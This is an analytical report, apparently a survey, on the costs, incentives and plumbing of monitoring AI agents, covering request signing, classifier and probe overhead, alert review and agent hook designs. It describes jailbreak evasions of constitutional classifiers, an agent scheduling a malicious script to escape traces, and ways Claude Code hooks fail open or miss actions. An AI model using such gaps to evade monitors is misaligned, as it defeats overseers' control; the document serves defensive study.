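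The same paper describes a retailer's lawsuit over a shopping agent that worked inside customers' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to announce that an AI agent was active. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted the retailer's preliminary injunction. That removed one immediate source of pressure to identify agents, but it doesn't settle whether agents may hide what they are. While few sites welcome agents, the benefit of signing may be negative for a developer in this position, a possibility the curve above does not allow for.

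Signing has spread somewhat since the end of 2025, when only one of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues examined signed its requests. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth*, an undated page by a vendor in this market, lists OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus among the operators that sign requests, and Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai among the platforms that support it. Customers of these platforms can check signatures, but the page gives no figure for how many do.

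Even wide adoption of agent signatures would leave some abuse in place. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) compares them to the standards that verify email senders, which greatly reduced some kinds of abuse without ending spam or phishing. A malicious operator can sign with its own key and lie about its purpose. It can also abandon a web address with a bad reputation and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents.

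### Records that must pass through every layer

A trace has a different problem, because it is incomplete if even one layer fails to pass it on. Suppose the record of the baker's application has to pass through five layers of the bank's stack, and each layer passes it on 80% of the time (an invented rate). If the failures are independent, the complete record arrives about 33% of the time (0.8^5 = 0.328).

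If the bank perfected one layer and left the other four at 80%, the figure would rise only to 41%. To deliver nine records in ten, every layer would have to succeed about 98% of the time. One firm's effort is therefore worth more when the others have already done their part. Raising one layer from 80% to 100% adds 8 percentage points if the other four are at 80%, but only about 1 point if they are at 50%.

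In practice, the layers' failures are unlikely to be independent. If each of the five layers fails on a fifth of the records, 80% would still arrive if they all failed on the same records, but none would if each failed on a different fifth. The March 2026 audit of content labels found that failures depended mostly on which company had made the image and which platform received it. Traces may follow the same pattern, so a bank with well-matched suppliers might get nearly every record while another bank gets almost none.

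The chain also raises the tipping point. Suppose a different firm runs each layer, a share x of the firms at every layer pass records on, and a complete trace is worth 3 to each firm involved. A firm that adopts gets this benefit only if the firms at the other four layers also pass records on, which has probability x^4. Its expected benefit is therefore 3x^4, which exceeds a cost of 1 only when x is above 76%, and a cost of 2 only when x is above 90%. The tipping points were 9% and 33.5% on the earlier curve, where each new adopter adds value separately.

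Signatures can also fail between the agent and the website. Meunier and Major warn that if a proxy (an intermediate server that forwards requests) rewrites a signed part of the request, the website can no longer verify the signature. The proxy could check the signature itself and report the result, but the website would then have to trust the proxy. Delegation is harder still. When an agent uses a browser hosted by another company, both can sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to a separate specification.

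### Six ways past the tipping point

Ozment and Schechter describe six remedies, each of which raises the benefit of adopting, lowers the cost, or gets enough firms to adopt at once. The last column continues the illustration with a cost of 2.

| Remedy | Example they give | What it would take if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate: every firm must adopt or pay a penalty | None in use; they considered it unworkable for the internet's directory | A penalty above 2 |
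| Partial mandate: only some firms must adopt | Card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS | Firms that make up more than 33.5% of potential adopters |
| Bundling: the mechanism comes with something useful | Encryption standards built into a new version of the Internet Protocol | An extra worth at least 2 more than it costs |
| Adoption inside one organisation | Companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices | Internal benefits above 2 |
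| Coordination: a group adopts together | A technology consortium of financial firms | Members that make up more than 33.5% |
| Subsidy: someone else pays part of the cost | US government funding for open-source software | 2 for the very first firm; a subsidy of 1 lowers the tipping point to 9% |

A mandate can force a firm to adopt even when the firm's costs exceed its benefits. Adoption may still be worthwhile for everyone together, but Ozment and Schechter point out that unless somebody compensates those firms, the planner has to expect resistance. They preferred to combine weaker measures, each of which could close part of the gap between costs and benefits.

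Their account of SSH, a secure way to give commands to a remote computer, shows how authentication can start inside an organisation. Staff mostly connected to their employer's own servers, so the employer got nearly the full benefit at once. The software also remembered which servers had authenticated themselves, and administrators could tell staff when to switch. The bank could similarly require its own agents to sign requests to its own databases. It knows every legitimate sender there, so it can safely reject requests from anyone else.

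Internal use doesn't always spread outwards, though. Companies adopted IPsec, another encryption standard, for private connections between staff and the office. These connections didn't benefit anyone outside the company, so they did little to encourage wider use. If the bank invents its own signature format, its internal system might work well and still be useless to the credit bureau.

A large intermediary can sometimes take the place of a coalition. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, who work at Cloudflare, state in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind the company's network. They also describe how Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chose otherwise. If Cloudflare switched on signature checks for all its customers, a fifth of websites would adopt them at once. In the illustration, that is enough when the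 tipping point is 9%, but not when it is 33.5% or 41%. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots, so its interest in such a change would be partly commercial.

The best available test of these remedies is DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the directory that translates domain names into internet addresses. In 2006, the US government was funding DNSSEC software and considering a partial mandate for its own agencies, while engineers were developing features to bundle with DNSSEC. Ozment and Schechter expected these measures together to ensure widespread adoption, but were unsure how quickly.

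Trammell (2018) reported in *Optional Security Is Not An Option* that 89% of top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, had signatures by 2016. But owners had correctly signed only about 1% of the names under .com, .net and .org, and fewer than 15% of internet users had software that checked signatures.

The remedies had therefore worked less well than their proponents hoped, but the pattern of adoption fits the model. Ozment and Schechter had argued that the operators of top-level domains did not depend on network effects, while the owners of individual names and the people who looked them up did. Adoption was high among the operators and low in the other two groups. Direct payment also seems to have helped. Trammell cites research that found much higher adoption where the operator of a top-level domain gave owners a financial incentive to sign correctly. Operators that pay may differ in other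 ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the cost of adoption remained even though the software was free.

Trammell's own explanation is that, after a firm adopts a security check, the check sometimes fails because of a mistake rather than an attack. If mistakes are much more common, users have an overwhelming incentive to switch the check off, especially when someone else made the mistake and they cannot fix it. In an invented example, a website checks a million signed requests, of which 10 are forgeries and 1,000 are honest requests altered by a proxy. Each blocked forgery saves $300 and each false failure costs $5 to sort out, so the site saves $3,000 but spends $5,000. With figures like these, a website would be right to stop checking, however many agents signed their requests.

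### When one firm pays and another benefits

Adoption can also stall even when a mechanism works for a firm that adopts it alone. Suppose an integrator sells the bank its onboarding agent and could add a check that costs $15,000 a year and prevents $50,000 of harm, such as wrongly rejected applications (both figures are invented). If the integrator bears 20% of the harm, the check saves it only $10,000, so it declines, even though the check is worth $35,000 more than it costs. It would buy the check only if it bore more than 30% of the harm, because only then would its savings exceed the cost.

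The bank might solve this by contract. If it bears half of the harm, the check saves it $25,000 a year, and it could pay the integrator to install it. Liebowitz and Margolis had this kind of private negotiation in mind. It works less well when the harm falls on people outside the contract. If the integrator bears 20%, the bank 5% and the applicants 75%, the two firms together save $12,500 and have no financial reason to spend $15,000. The applicants would gain $37,500, but they don't know about the check and can't easily organise to pay for it.

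DNSSEC split costs and benefits in a similar way. Ozment and Schechter cite an engineer's estimate that full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth a top-level domain's operator needed to serve its records. The engineer saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for those operators, since much of the protection went to people looking up names. Operators eventually adopted DNSSEC widely, but Ozment and Schechter had pointed out that the body overseeing them could require it, and that they might act early to avoid a rule. An applicant harmed by an onboarding agent has no comparable authority over the integrator.

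Split incentives and network effects also compound each other. In the earlier illustration, a firm with a cost of 2 gains 3 when everyone adopts. If 40% of that benefit goes to its customers, the firm gains at most 1.8, which is less than its cost. It will then not adopt even if every other firm does, so there is no tipping point.

Firms can shift costs onto each other more easily when nobody knows who is responsible for a failure. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) draws on research into accountability in AI supply chains (Cobbe and colleagues, 2023) and argues that responsibility is harder to assign when different organisations supply the model, the interface, the integration and the daily operation. If the onboarding agent rejects the baker because the model misread her passport, the integrator can blame the model developer, the developer can blame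 the integrator's instructions, and both can say that the bank should have reviewed the case. Each firm can then expect to bear less of the harm than if the cause were clear.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend making a named person responsible for the safety of the whole deployed system. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it does not show how often firms escape responsibility in this way. A named person at the bank would also need records from the other firms to find the cause, and supplying them may be against those firms' interests.

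The market could still reward a careful integrator if the bank could recognise one. Suppose a working check would save the bank $40,000, but the bank thinks that only a quarter of advertised checks work. It would then value an advertised check at $10,000, less than the $15,000 that an honest vendor spends on a working one. The honest vendor has to absorb the difference or drop the check, while a vendor with a useless check can charge the same price. The honest vendor could recover its cost only if the bank believed that at least 37.5% of advertised checks worked. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the difficulty of selling a good used car to buyers who suspect it is a bad one.

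Ozment and Schechter describe something similar in the market for certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Prices fell to as little as $20 as certificates became a commodity. To cut costs, issuers inspected applicants less thoroughly, and the industry's confidence in certificates declined. Customers apparently chose on price because a hastily issued certificate worked about as well for them as a carefully checked one.

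AI buyers face a similar difficulty. Test scores are easy to compare, but Kasneci and Kasneci warn that firms can use a good score to justify deployment even when the test provides little evidence about long interactions or tool use. Evidence of human review can also mislead if the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to overturn a decision. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch. A bank could ask an integrator for both figures before buying.

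### Internal logs and the effect of incidents

An internal log's value to the bank does not depend on what other firms do, so b(x) is a flat line and there is no tipping point. If the benefit exceeds the cost, the bank should start logging at once. A bank that leaves such a log switched off must have a reason other than waiting for competitors, perhaps storage costs, legal risk or a harm that falls on someone else. A campaign to persuade competitors to adopt together would therefore not help.

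The evidence on availability roughly fits this distinction. In Ansari's survey, vendors sold more of the enforcement mechanisms, most of which a customer can use alone, than of the verification mechanisms, which often need a second party to check the result. Vendors may be building what their customers ask for, as the model implies. But several of the missing mechanisms are technically difficult, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

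Firms also have to guess what a mechanism is worth to them, whereas the model assumes they know. They tend to guess lower after a long period without trouble. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that repeated good results can lead users to trust a system more than the evidence warrants, while severe failures may be too rare to correct that trust. A bank whose agent has processed 10,000 applications without a known error may conclude that its monitor is a waste of money, even if nobody has checked closely enough to find errors.

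An incident can quickly reverse that judgement without changing the technology or its price. Suppose a serious failure convinces firms that a mechanism is worth 1 to each of them even if nobody else adopts it. At a cost of 2, the tipping point falls from 33.5% to 9%. If 10% of firms already use the mechanism, the rest now have reason to adopt it.

The clearest precedent is web encryption. Trammell credits Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance with accelerating its adoption, and the encrypted share of web traffic passed half in 2017. He attributes the change to a coordinated effort by many organisations, for which the disclosures provided a "call to arms". Each website also benefited immediately from adopting encryption, and automation had made certificates cheaper and reduced mistakes. Because these changes happened together, it isn't possible to say how much the disclosures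 would have achieved alone.

If firms wait for an incident before adopting a safety mechanism, the harm comes first, and they tend to protect only against failures that have already happened. Ozment and Schechter observed that DNSSEC might have spread naturally if most attacks had targeted the domain name system, but attackers had easier targets. Getting firms to adopt it before such attacks was much harder. Early adoption may be similarly hard for mechanisms that trace failures across several companies' agents, since a firm that has never investigated such a failure has little sense of how much a missing record would hurt it.

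The effect of an incident can also fade. Suppose adoption has reached 25% when firms stop worrying and return to their earlier estimates. The benefit to the next firm is then 1.75, below the cost of 2, so new adoption stops. Firms that paid a one-off cost will probably keep what they installed. Firms that pay every year, for example to have staff review alerts, have a reason to cut back, and each one that does lowers the benefit for the rest. Whether the effect lasts may therefore depend on how much firms commit while they are still alarmed, such as by building the mechanism into their software or writing it into multi-year contracts.

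## What monitoring costs in computing, storage and review

The adoption model represented a firm's cost as a single number, c. For monitoring, c combines the computing needed to record and check an agent's work, the delay this adds, storage, and engineers' and reviewers' time. Researchers have measured the computing costs fairly well, and some have fallen sharply since 2025. Fewer figures exist for labour, which may now be the larger expense for many firms.

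### Recording an agent's work

Recording which models and tools an agent called takes very little computing and storage. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used OpenTelemetry's software to trace agent applications such as coding and research assistants. Tracing added 0.1% to the time each request took. The average trace was 4.6 MB, and the largest was 27.46 MB. About three-quarters of the data written to disk was the model's input and output text, so a firm that stored only timings and tool names would need much less space.

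Suppose the bank's onboarding agents handle 5,000 applications a day, and each application produces a trace of average size. The traces would take up 23 GB a day, or 8.4 TB a year. At an assumed price of $0.025 per gigabyte per month, storing a full year of traces would cost about $210 a month.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would find it impractical to retain and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call. At this volume, processing could be the problem, since services that make logs searchable typically charge far more than plain storage does. Retention alone doesn't look like the problem, though stored records can also create legal costs beyond the storage bill.

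More thorough recording slows the agent down more. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent writes a malicious script and schedules it to run an hour later. The agent framework's trace can show the agent writing the script but not the script running, because the operating system runs it after the agent has finished. The paper's tool labels each file, process and network connection the agent touches, so an investigator can link the later damage to the model call that caused it.

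On three coding tasks, the tool added between 4.5% and 8.0% to completion time. AgentSight, an earlier tool that can't follow delayed effects, added between 1.7% and 4.5%. Each figure averages only five runs, and a partial version of the new tool appeared to make one task 0.1% faster, so differences of one or two percentage points may be noise. In the worst case, a 100-second task took eight seconds longer, which would hardly matter to someone waiting for the result.

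### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Checking content takes more computing than recording it, because another model usually has to read it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking all traffic with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing in some launches, which is equal to 19% of the computing used for everything else.

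The best-documented attempt to reduce this cost is Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers, which guard against universal jailbreaks. These are prompting strategies that get past a model's refusals on most questions in a dangerous field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated example conversations from these rules, and the team trained two classifiers on the conversations, one that screened the user's prompt and another that scored the answer after every token and could stop it partway through.

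An early prototype of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers was hard to break but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For the next version, Anthropic used smaller classifiers, expanded the list of harmless topics and reset the thresholds. In automated tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this version blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That rise amounts to about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the research, notes that it was not statistically significant.

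Attackers then found that they could avoid detection by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. It was harder to evade but used 50% more computing power, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

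| Design | Cost of checking (original design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier on everything, larger one on what it flags | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe on everything, larger classifier on what it flags | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

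The probe in the final design is a very small classifier that reads activations the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The security gains are less certain than the savings because the last three vulnerability rates are based on only two, five and one successful attacks.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the final system's overhead as roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The earlier 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the widely repeated fall from 23% to 1% compares overheads on two different models. The relative compute figures in the table still suggest a reduction of about that size, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

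The size of the improvement in wrongful refusals depends on which earlier rate is used. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the original design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The new rate comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic without acting on it. It includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%.

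### How two-stage checking saves money

The last two designs in the table are examples of two-stage checking, in which a cheap check reads everything and an expensive check reads only what the cheap one flags. The cost is

cost = c1 + p·c2

where c1 is the cost of the cheap check, c2 is the cost of running the expensive check on all traffic, and p is the share of traffic flagged. Suppose the cheap check adds 0.5% to the cost of running the model, the expensive check would add 24%, and the cheap check flags 2% of traffic. The total is 0.5% + 0.02 × 24%, or about 1%.

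Anthropic's results fit this formula. Taking the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic as 1, the small classifier used about 0.33 and flagged roughly 10% of traffic for the larger one, for a total of 0.43. The probe used almost no compute and flagged 5.5%, for a total of 0.055. This is an eightfold reduction, the same as Cunningham and colleagues report. Some of the earlier savings came from a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier, which cut compute threefold by itself.

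The savings shrink when p is large. If the bank wants to detect misuse of personal data, a crude check might flag 40% of onboarding calls, because nearly all of them contain such data. The total in the example would then be about 10%. The check has to distinguish suspicious uses of a passport number from ordinary ones, which is harder than recognising a passport number. Kramár and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with cyberattacks, because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work.

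Two-stage checking also misses whatever the cheap check fails to flag. If the cheap check catches 95% of harmful requests and the expensive check catches 95% of the ones it receives, the system catches about 90%. A firm can lower the cheap check's threshold to miss fewer, since a mistaken flag only triggers the expensive check, but this raises p. Google DeepMind's design uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and runs a language model only for scores in between. In one test, Kramár and colleagues found that this combination outperformed the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapted to the defence.

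Most deployers can't run probes themselves, because only whoever runs the inference engine can read the model's activations. A bank that rents a model through an API must either rely on the supplier to run the probe or send the text to a separate monitor. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a page from a marketplace for AI models, lists one such monitor at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million tokens written.

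At those prices, the bill depends mostly on how often the monitor reads the record. Suppose the record of one bank application grows steadily to 20,000 tokens over 30 tool calls, and each verdict takes 200 tokens. Reading the finished record once costs about 0.16 cents. Reading everything so far before each tool call costs about 2.5 cents, because the monitor rereads the early steps many times. At 5,000 applications a day, the first approach costs about $2,800 a year and the second about $46,000. Reusing earlier computations could reduce the larger figure.

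The cheaper option, monitoring after the agent has finished, can't stop a tool call. OpenAI accepted this limitation for its internal coding agents. Its monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of completion, according to IT Brief UK. This adds no delay to the agent's work and could shorten an incident like Meta's two-hour data exposure, but it happens too late to prevent a payment. For some of its products, OpenAI runs checks alongside the model, so users don't have to wait and the company can still intervene if it finds something unsafe.

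### False alarms and the cost of review

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose agents make a million calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that detects 99% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will produce about 10 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in a hundred will be real.

Better detection would barely change that ratio, because the monitor already catches nearly everything. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%. A second monitor could achieve this by dismissing 99% of the false alerts and keeping the real ones, but only if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so combining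 different kinds of monitor may help.

Reviewing alerts can easily cost more than running the monitor. The bank's 5,000 applications involve 150,000 tool calls a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 150 false alerts a day. If each takes five minutes to review and reviewers cost $50 an hour, the reviews would cost about $228,000 a year, five times as much as the more expensive monitoring option.

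Five minutes may also be too little. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer has to decide whether an onboarding agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as skill in sorting alerts. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. An overloaded review team therefore lowers the monitor's effective detection rate, even if the monitor scored well in testing.

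The number of alerts that people must review can be manageable. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 to human reviewers, or about seven a day. Many of those came from deliberate tests. The count depends on how serious a case must be before OpenAI escalates it, and doesn't include harmful sessions the monitor missed.

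A firm can avoid review by letting the software block flagged calls automatically, but then each false alarm interrupts someone's work. A false-alarm rate that chatbot users would hardly notice can be a nuisance in an agent, because an agent makes many calls per task. If each of an application's 30 tool calls has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 3% of applications will be interrupted (1 − 0.999^30), or roughly 150 a day at the bank.

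### Sampling and risk tiers

Network engineers faced a similar problem when traffic grew too large to record in full. They turned to sampling, using protocols such as NetFlow, which summarises traffic. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of logging one packet in every 1,000 and recommend that firms be similarly selective when monitoring agents.

Sampling works well only for common problems. If a fault affects 5% of the bank's applications, a 1% sample contains 50 applications a day, of which two or three will show the fault. But if 10 out of a million daily calls are harmful, a sample of one in 1,000 will include a harmful call about once every 100 days. Sampling can still help with rare harms indirectly, because reviewers reading randomly selected unflagged cases may discover a type of failure that the monitor doesn't detect.

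The bank would need to sample whole applications rather than individual calls. If it kept each call with a probability of 10%, it would almost never have a complete trace of a 30-call application. It could instead hold every trace briefly, then keep all those that ended in an error or alert and a random sample of the rest. This would reduce long-term storage, but the bank would keep the trace of a failure that triggered no error or alert only if it happened to be in the random sample.

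Risk tiers allocate monitoring according to what each agent does. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that engineering budgets currently drive decisions about monitoring, and that an agent checking loan applications for compliance deserves more of it than one summarising meetings. Suppose 2% of the bank's calls come from agents that can open accounts or move money. Applying the 24% check to those agents and the 0.5% check to the rest would add about 1% overall, the same as the two-stage example. Unlike in that example, the 24% check would cover every call from the riskiest agents, including calls the 0.5% check would not flag.

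The weakness of tiers is that someone has to predict which agents are dangerous. Srikumar and Nguyen raise this objection to relying on sandboxes alone, but it also applies to their own proposal. Many firms would probably have put an office assistant that reads email in a low tier, yet the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw exposed sensitive files through such an assistant. Assigning tiers by what an agent can access, rather than by its job, would avoid some of these mistakes. Reviewing a small random sample from every tier might reveal others.

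### Whether cheaper checks will remove the barrier

There is a good case that computing overhead will soon stop being a serious obstacle to monitoring. Within about a year, Anthropic reduced the overhead of its classifiers from about 25% to about 1%, and Google has also put probes into production. If computation were the main barrier to adoption, that barrier would be disappearing quickly.

The engineering cost is less likely to fall at the same rate. Even with Google's infrastructure, Kramár and colleagues found it difficult to train probes on long inputs, and training directly on those inputs raised training costs more than tenfold. During Anthropic's first public test, a bug in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Conventional classifiers also need thousands of hand-labelled examples, and OpenAI notes that they must be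 retrained whenever the policy changes. Firms with less experience may not know where to start. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods.

A small integrator spreads these fixed costs over far fewer calls. In the following invented comparison, each model call costs 2 cents, and building and maintaining a monitor costs $300,000 a year.

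| | Small integrator | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per year | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Model bill | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Engineering | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total monitoring cost with a 24% check | $348,000 | $48.3 million |
| Total monitoring cost with a 1% check | $302,000 | $2.3 million |
| Saving from the cheaper check | 13% | 95% |

The large provider would probably spend more on engineering than the table assumes, but it would still save 90% if it spent ten times that amount. For the small integrator, monitoring would still cost more than the model.

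Small firms don't have to build everything themselves, which is the best reply to this argument. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy as input along with the content, so a firm can change the rules without training a new classifier. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* also describes ROOST, a $27 million non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed to develop shared safety tools for smaller platforms.

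These tools replace some fixed costs with running costs. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguard models can be slow and need a lot of compute, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. The integrator also has to write a policy, connect the monitor to its agent (perhaps once for each vendor's format), adjust the thresholds to its own traffic and pay reviewers. If shared tools cut its engineering bill from $300,000 to $60,000, monitoring with a 1% check would still add 31% to its model bill, excluding the cost of reviewing alerts.

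Growth in agent use could also offset falling prices. If the bank's agents make ten times as many calls and the false-alarm rate stays the same, its reviewers will receive ten times as many alerts, however cheap the monitor becomes. A cloud platform could build a monitor once and spread the engineering cost over thousands of customers. But it knows less than the bank about what each call is for, so it may struggle to keep false alarms low.

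## Missing connection points and incompatible formats

Even an accurate monitor that is cheap to run is useless if the surrounding software has no place to connect it. A tool-call monitor needs a hook that fires before each call, data it can parse, and a way to return a decision before the tool runs. A reasoning monitor needs access to the reasoning text, and an activation monitor needs code inside the inference engine. Some coding agents now have good hooks for tool calls, but access to reasoning and activations depends heavily on the vendor.

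Access can also depend on settings that seem unrelated to monitoring. Ansari found that Google's platform can log requests and responses for other developers' models only if the customer uses a regional address rather than the global one.

### A hook in Claude Code, step by step

Anthropic publishes detailed documentation for the hooks in Claude Code, its coding agent. The main example in the hook reference is a script that stops the agent from deleting whole directories.

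1. A developer registers the script in a settings file for the event "PreToolUse", which fires after the model has written a tool call and before the tool runs.
2. The model asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a command that deletes a directory and everything in it, and the event fires.
3. Claude Code compares the tool's name and the command with the filters in the settings file. If the model had asked to run some tests instead, the filters would not match and the script would not start.
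4. Claude Code starts the script and sends it the tool's name, the full command and an identifier for the call. If a sub-agent made the call, the data also identifies the sub-agent.
5. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and returns the decision "deny".
6. Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model the reason.

A hook can also return "allow", "ask" (let the user decide) or "defer" (pause the run so another program can collect an answer). If hooks disagree, the order of precedence is "deny", "defer", "ask", then "allow". A hook that returns nothing leaves the call to the normal permission checks. Administrators can centrally install hooks that staff can't disable from their own settings.

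By default, the tool call usually goes ahead if the hook script crashes, runs past its time limit, or isn't at the path in the settings file. One misspelt path can therefore let every command through, with only an error notice in the transcript. Exit code 2 blocks the call, but exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure, doesn't. From version 2.1.295 on, developers can set a hook to block the action if it fails, but they have to do this for each hook.

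Whether that default is sensible depends on why hooks fail. Suppose a hook fails at random on 0.1% of calls, with the earlier figures of 150,000 tool calls a day and 10 harmful calls in a million. Blocking calls when the hook fails would interrupt 150 calls a day, nearly all of them harmless, while allowing them would let a harmful call through unchecked about once every 22 months. Allowing them seems reasonable for most tools, though perhaps not for one that moves money.

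However, many failures aren't random. If the path is misspelt, the hook fails on every call, and one or two harmful calls would go unchecked every day. An attacker who found an input that crashed the script could choose when it failed.

A working hook can also miss actions. A filter for Bash, the usual command-line tool, never fires on a Windows machine where the agent uses PowerShell. When a user mentions a file with the @ sign, Claude Code normally adds its contents to the prompt without a tool call, so a hook on file reading doesn't fire. A log built from these hooks could omit a file that the model had read. Anthropic describes the command filter as "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for firm prohibitions.

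Other developers have adopted a similar design. Command Code's *Hooks Reference* describes a coding agent with the same event names, the same exit code for blocking and the same field for the decision. A script written for one agent could probably run in the other with few changes, which suggests that an informal standard is emerging. Command Code also shares the permissive default of letting the tool run if the hook's output is invalid.

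### Four designs for filters and reasoning

Model API vendors have converged much less. All four in Ansari's survey filter outputs, but each does it differently. The table is based on their documentation as of May 2026.

| Vendor | Output filter | What the customer controls | Reasoning available to the customer's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (Bedrock) | A paid layer between the model and the user | Harm categories and thresholds | Whatever the model's developer provides |
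| Anthropic | Enforcement on its own servers | How its software responds to a refusal | Full text, a summary, or only a signature |
| OpenAI | A separate, free moderation endpoint | When to call it and what to do with the result | Summaries only |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Adjustable filters in the model API | One of five thresholds for each of four harm categories | Only a signature (people can read the full text in a console) |

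Suppose the bank moves its onboarding agent from Google to OpenAI. At Google, the bank chose thresholds and the platform applied them to the model's answers. At OpenAI, the bank's own code has to send the text to the moderation endpoint and act on the result. If a developer forgets to send the text, the endpoint checks nothing. OpenAI's software for building agents also includes guardrails for inputs, outputs and tools, but the bank would have to set them up separately. If the bank moved to Anthropic instead, its engineers would have no threshold to adjust, but its software would need to recognise the signal that marks a refusal.

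The differences also make logs hard to compare. If the bank's records show that AWS blocked 0.5% of answers and Anthropic blocked 0.2%, the bank can't tell from those figures which model produced more harmful text, because the bank chose the thresholds AWS applied, while Anthropic chose its own rules.

Variety among vendors' filters has some value, since an attack that gets past one may fail against another. But a bank that sends each request to only one vendor gets little of that benefit, and its engineers still have to learn every design.

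Reasoning traces differ even more between providers. Anthropic lets customers choose how much reasoning they receive, while OpenAI withholds the raw text as a safety measure. Suppose the onboarding agent's full reasoning includes the sentence "The applicant lives in a district with many defaults, so I should look for grounds to decline." A monitor could flag that sentence, but a summary might reduce it to "identified grounds for refusal", which would look normal. A monitor that works well on full text would therefore need to be tested again on summaries, and it couldn't run on the signatures that Google's API returns.

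These signatures have a different purpose. When the agent framework sends a credit report to the model, it also returns the model's earlier reasoning. The vendor's server checks the signature to confirm that its own model produced that reasoning, which makes it harder to insert invented reasoning between steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects the request if a required signature is missing.

Full text has limits too. Ansari cautions that current evidence doesn't establish that visible reasoning accurately reflects how a model reached its answer.

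### Reading activations inside the engine

Activations exist only briefly, in the memory of the chips that run the model. No vendor in Ansari's survey exposes them through its API, so a bank that wants to run its own probes has to host an open model.

Even then, the engine may not cooperate. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, explain that vLLM, the open-source engine mentioned earlier, does not by itself support reading or changing a model's internal states. Engines save time and memory by dropping features that are available while developers are building a model. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, describe the optimisations that cause the most trouble:

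- The engine combines tokens from many requests into one batch, so a probe has to work out which numbers belong to the baker's application.
- The engine records a sequence of chip operations once, as a "CUDA graph", and then replays it without involving the main processor. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the main processor, so the replay skips it.
- A technique called FlashAttention calculates how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, but discards these scores as it goes. A monitor that needs the scores has nothing to read.

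Developers can make ordinary hooks work by switching off CUDA graphs, as the sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) does, but this slows the engine even on requests nobody is monitoring. The code also turns on a vLLM option with "insecure" in its name, which a bank's security team might reject.

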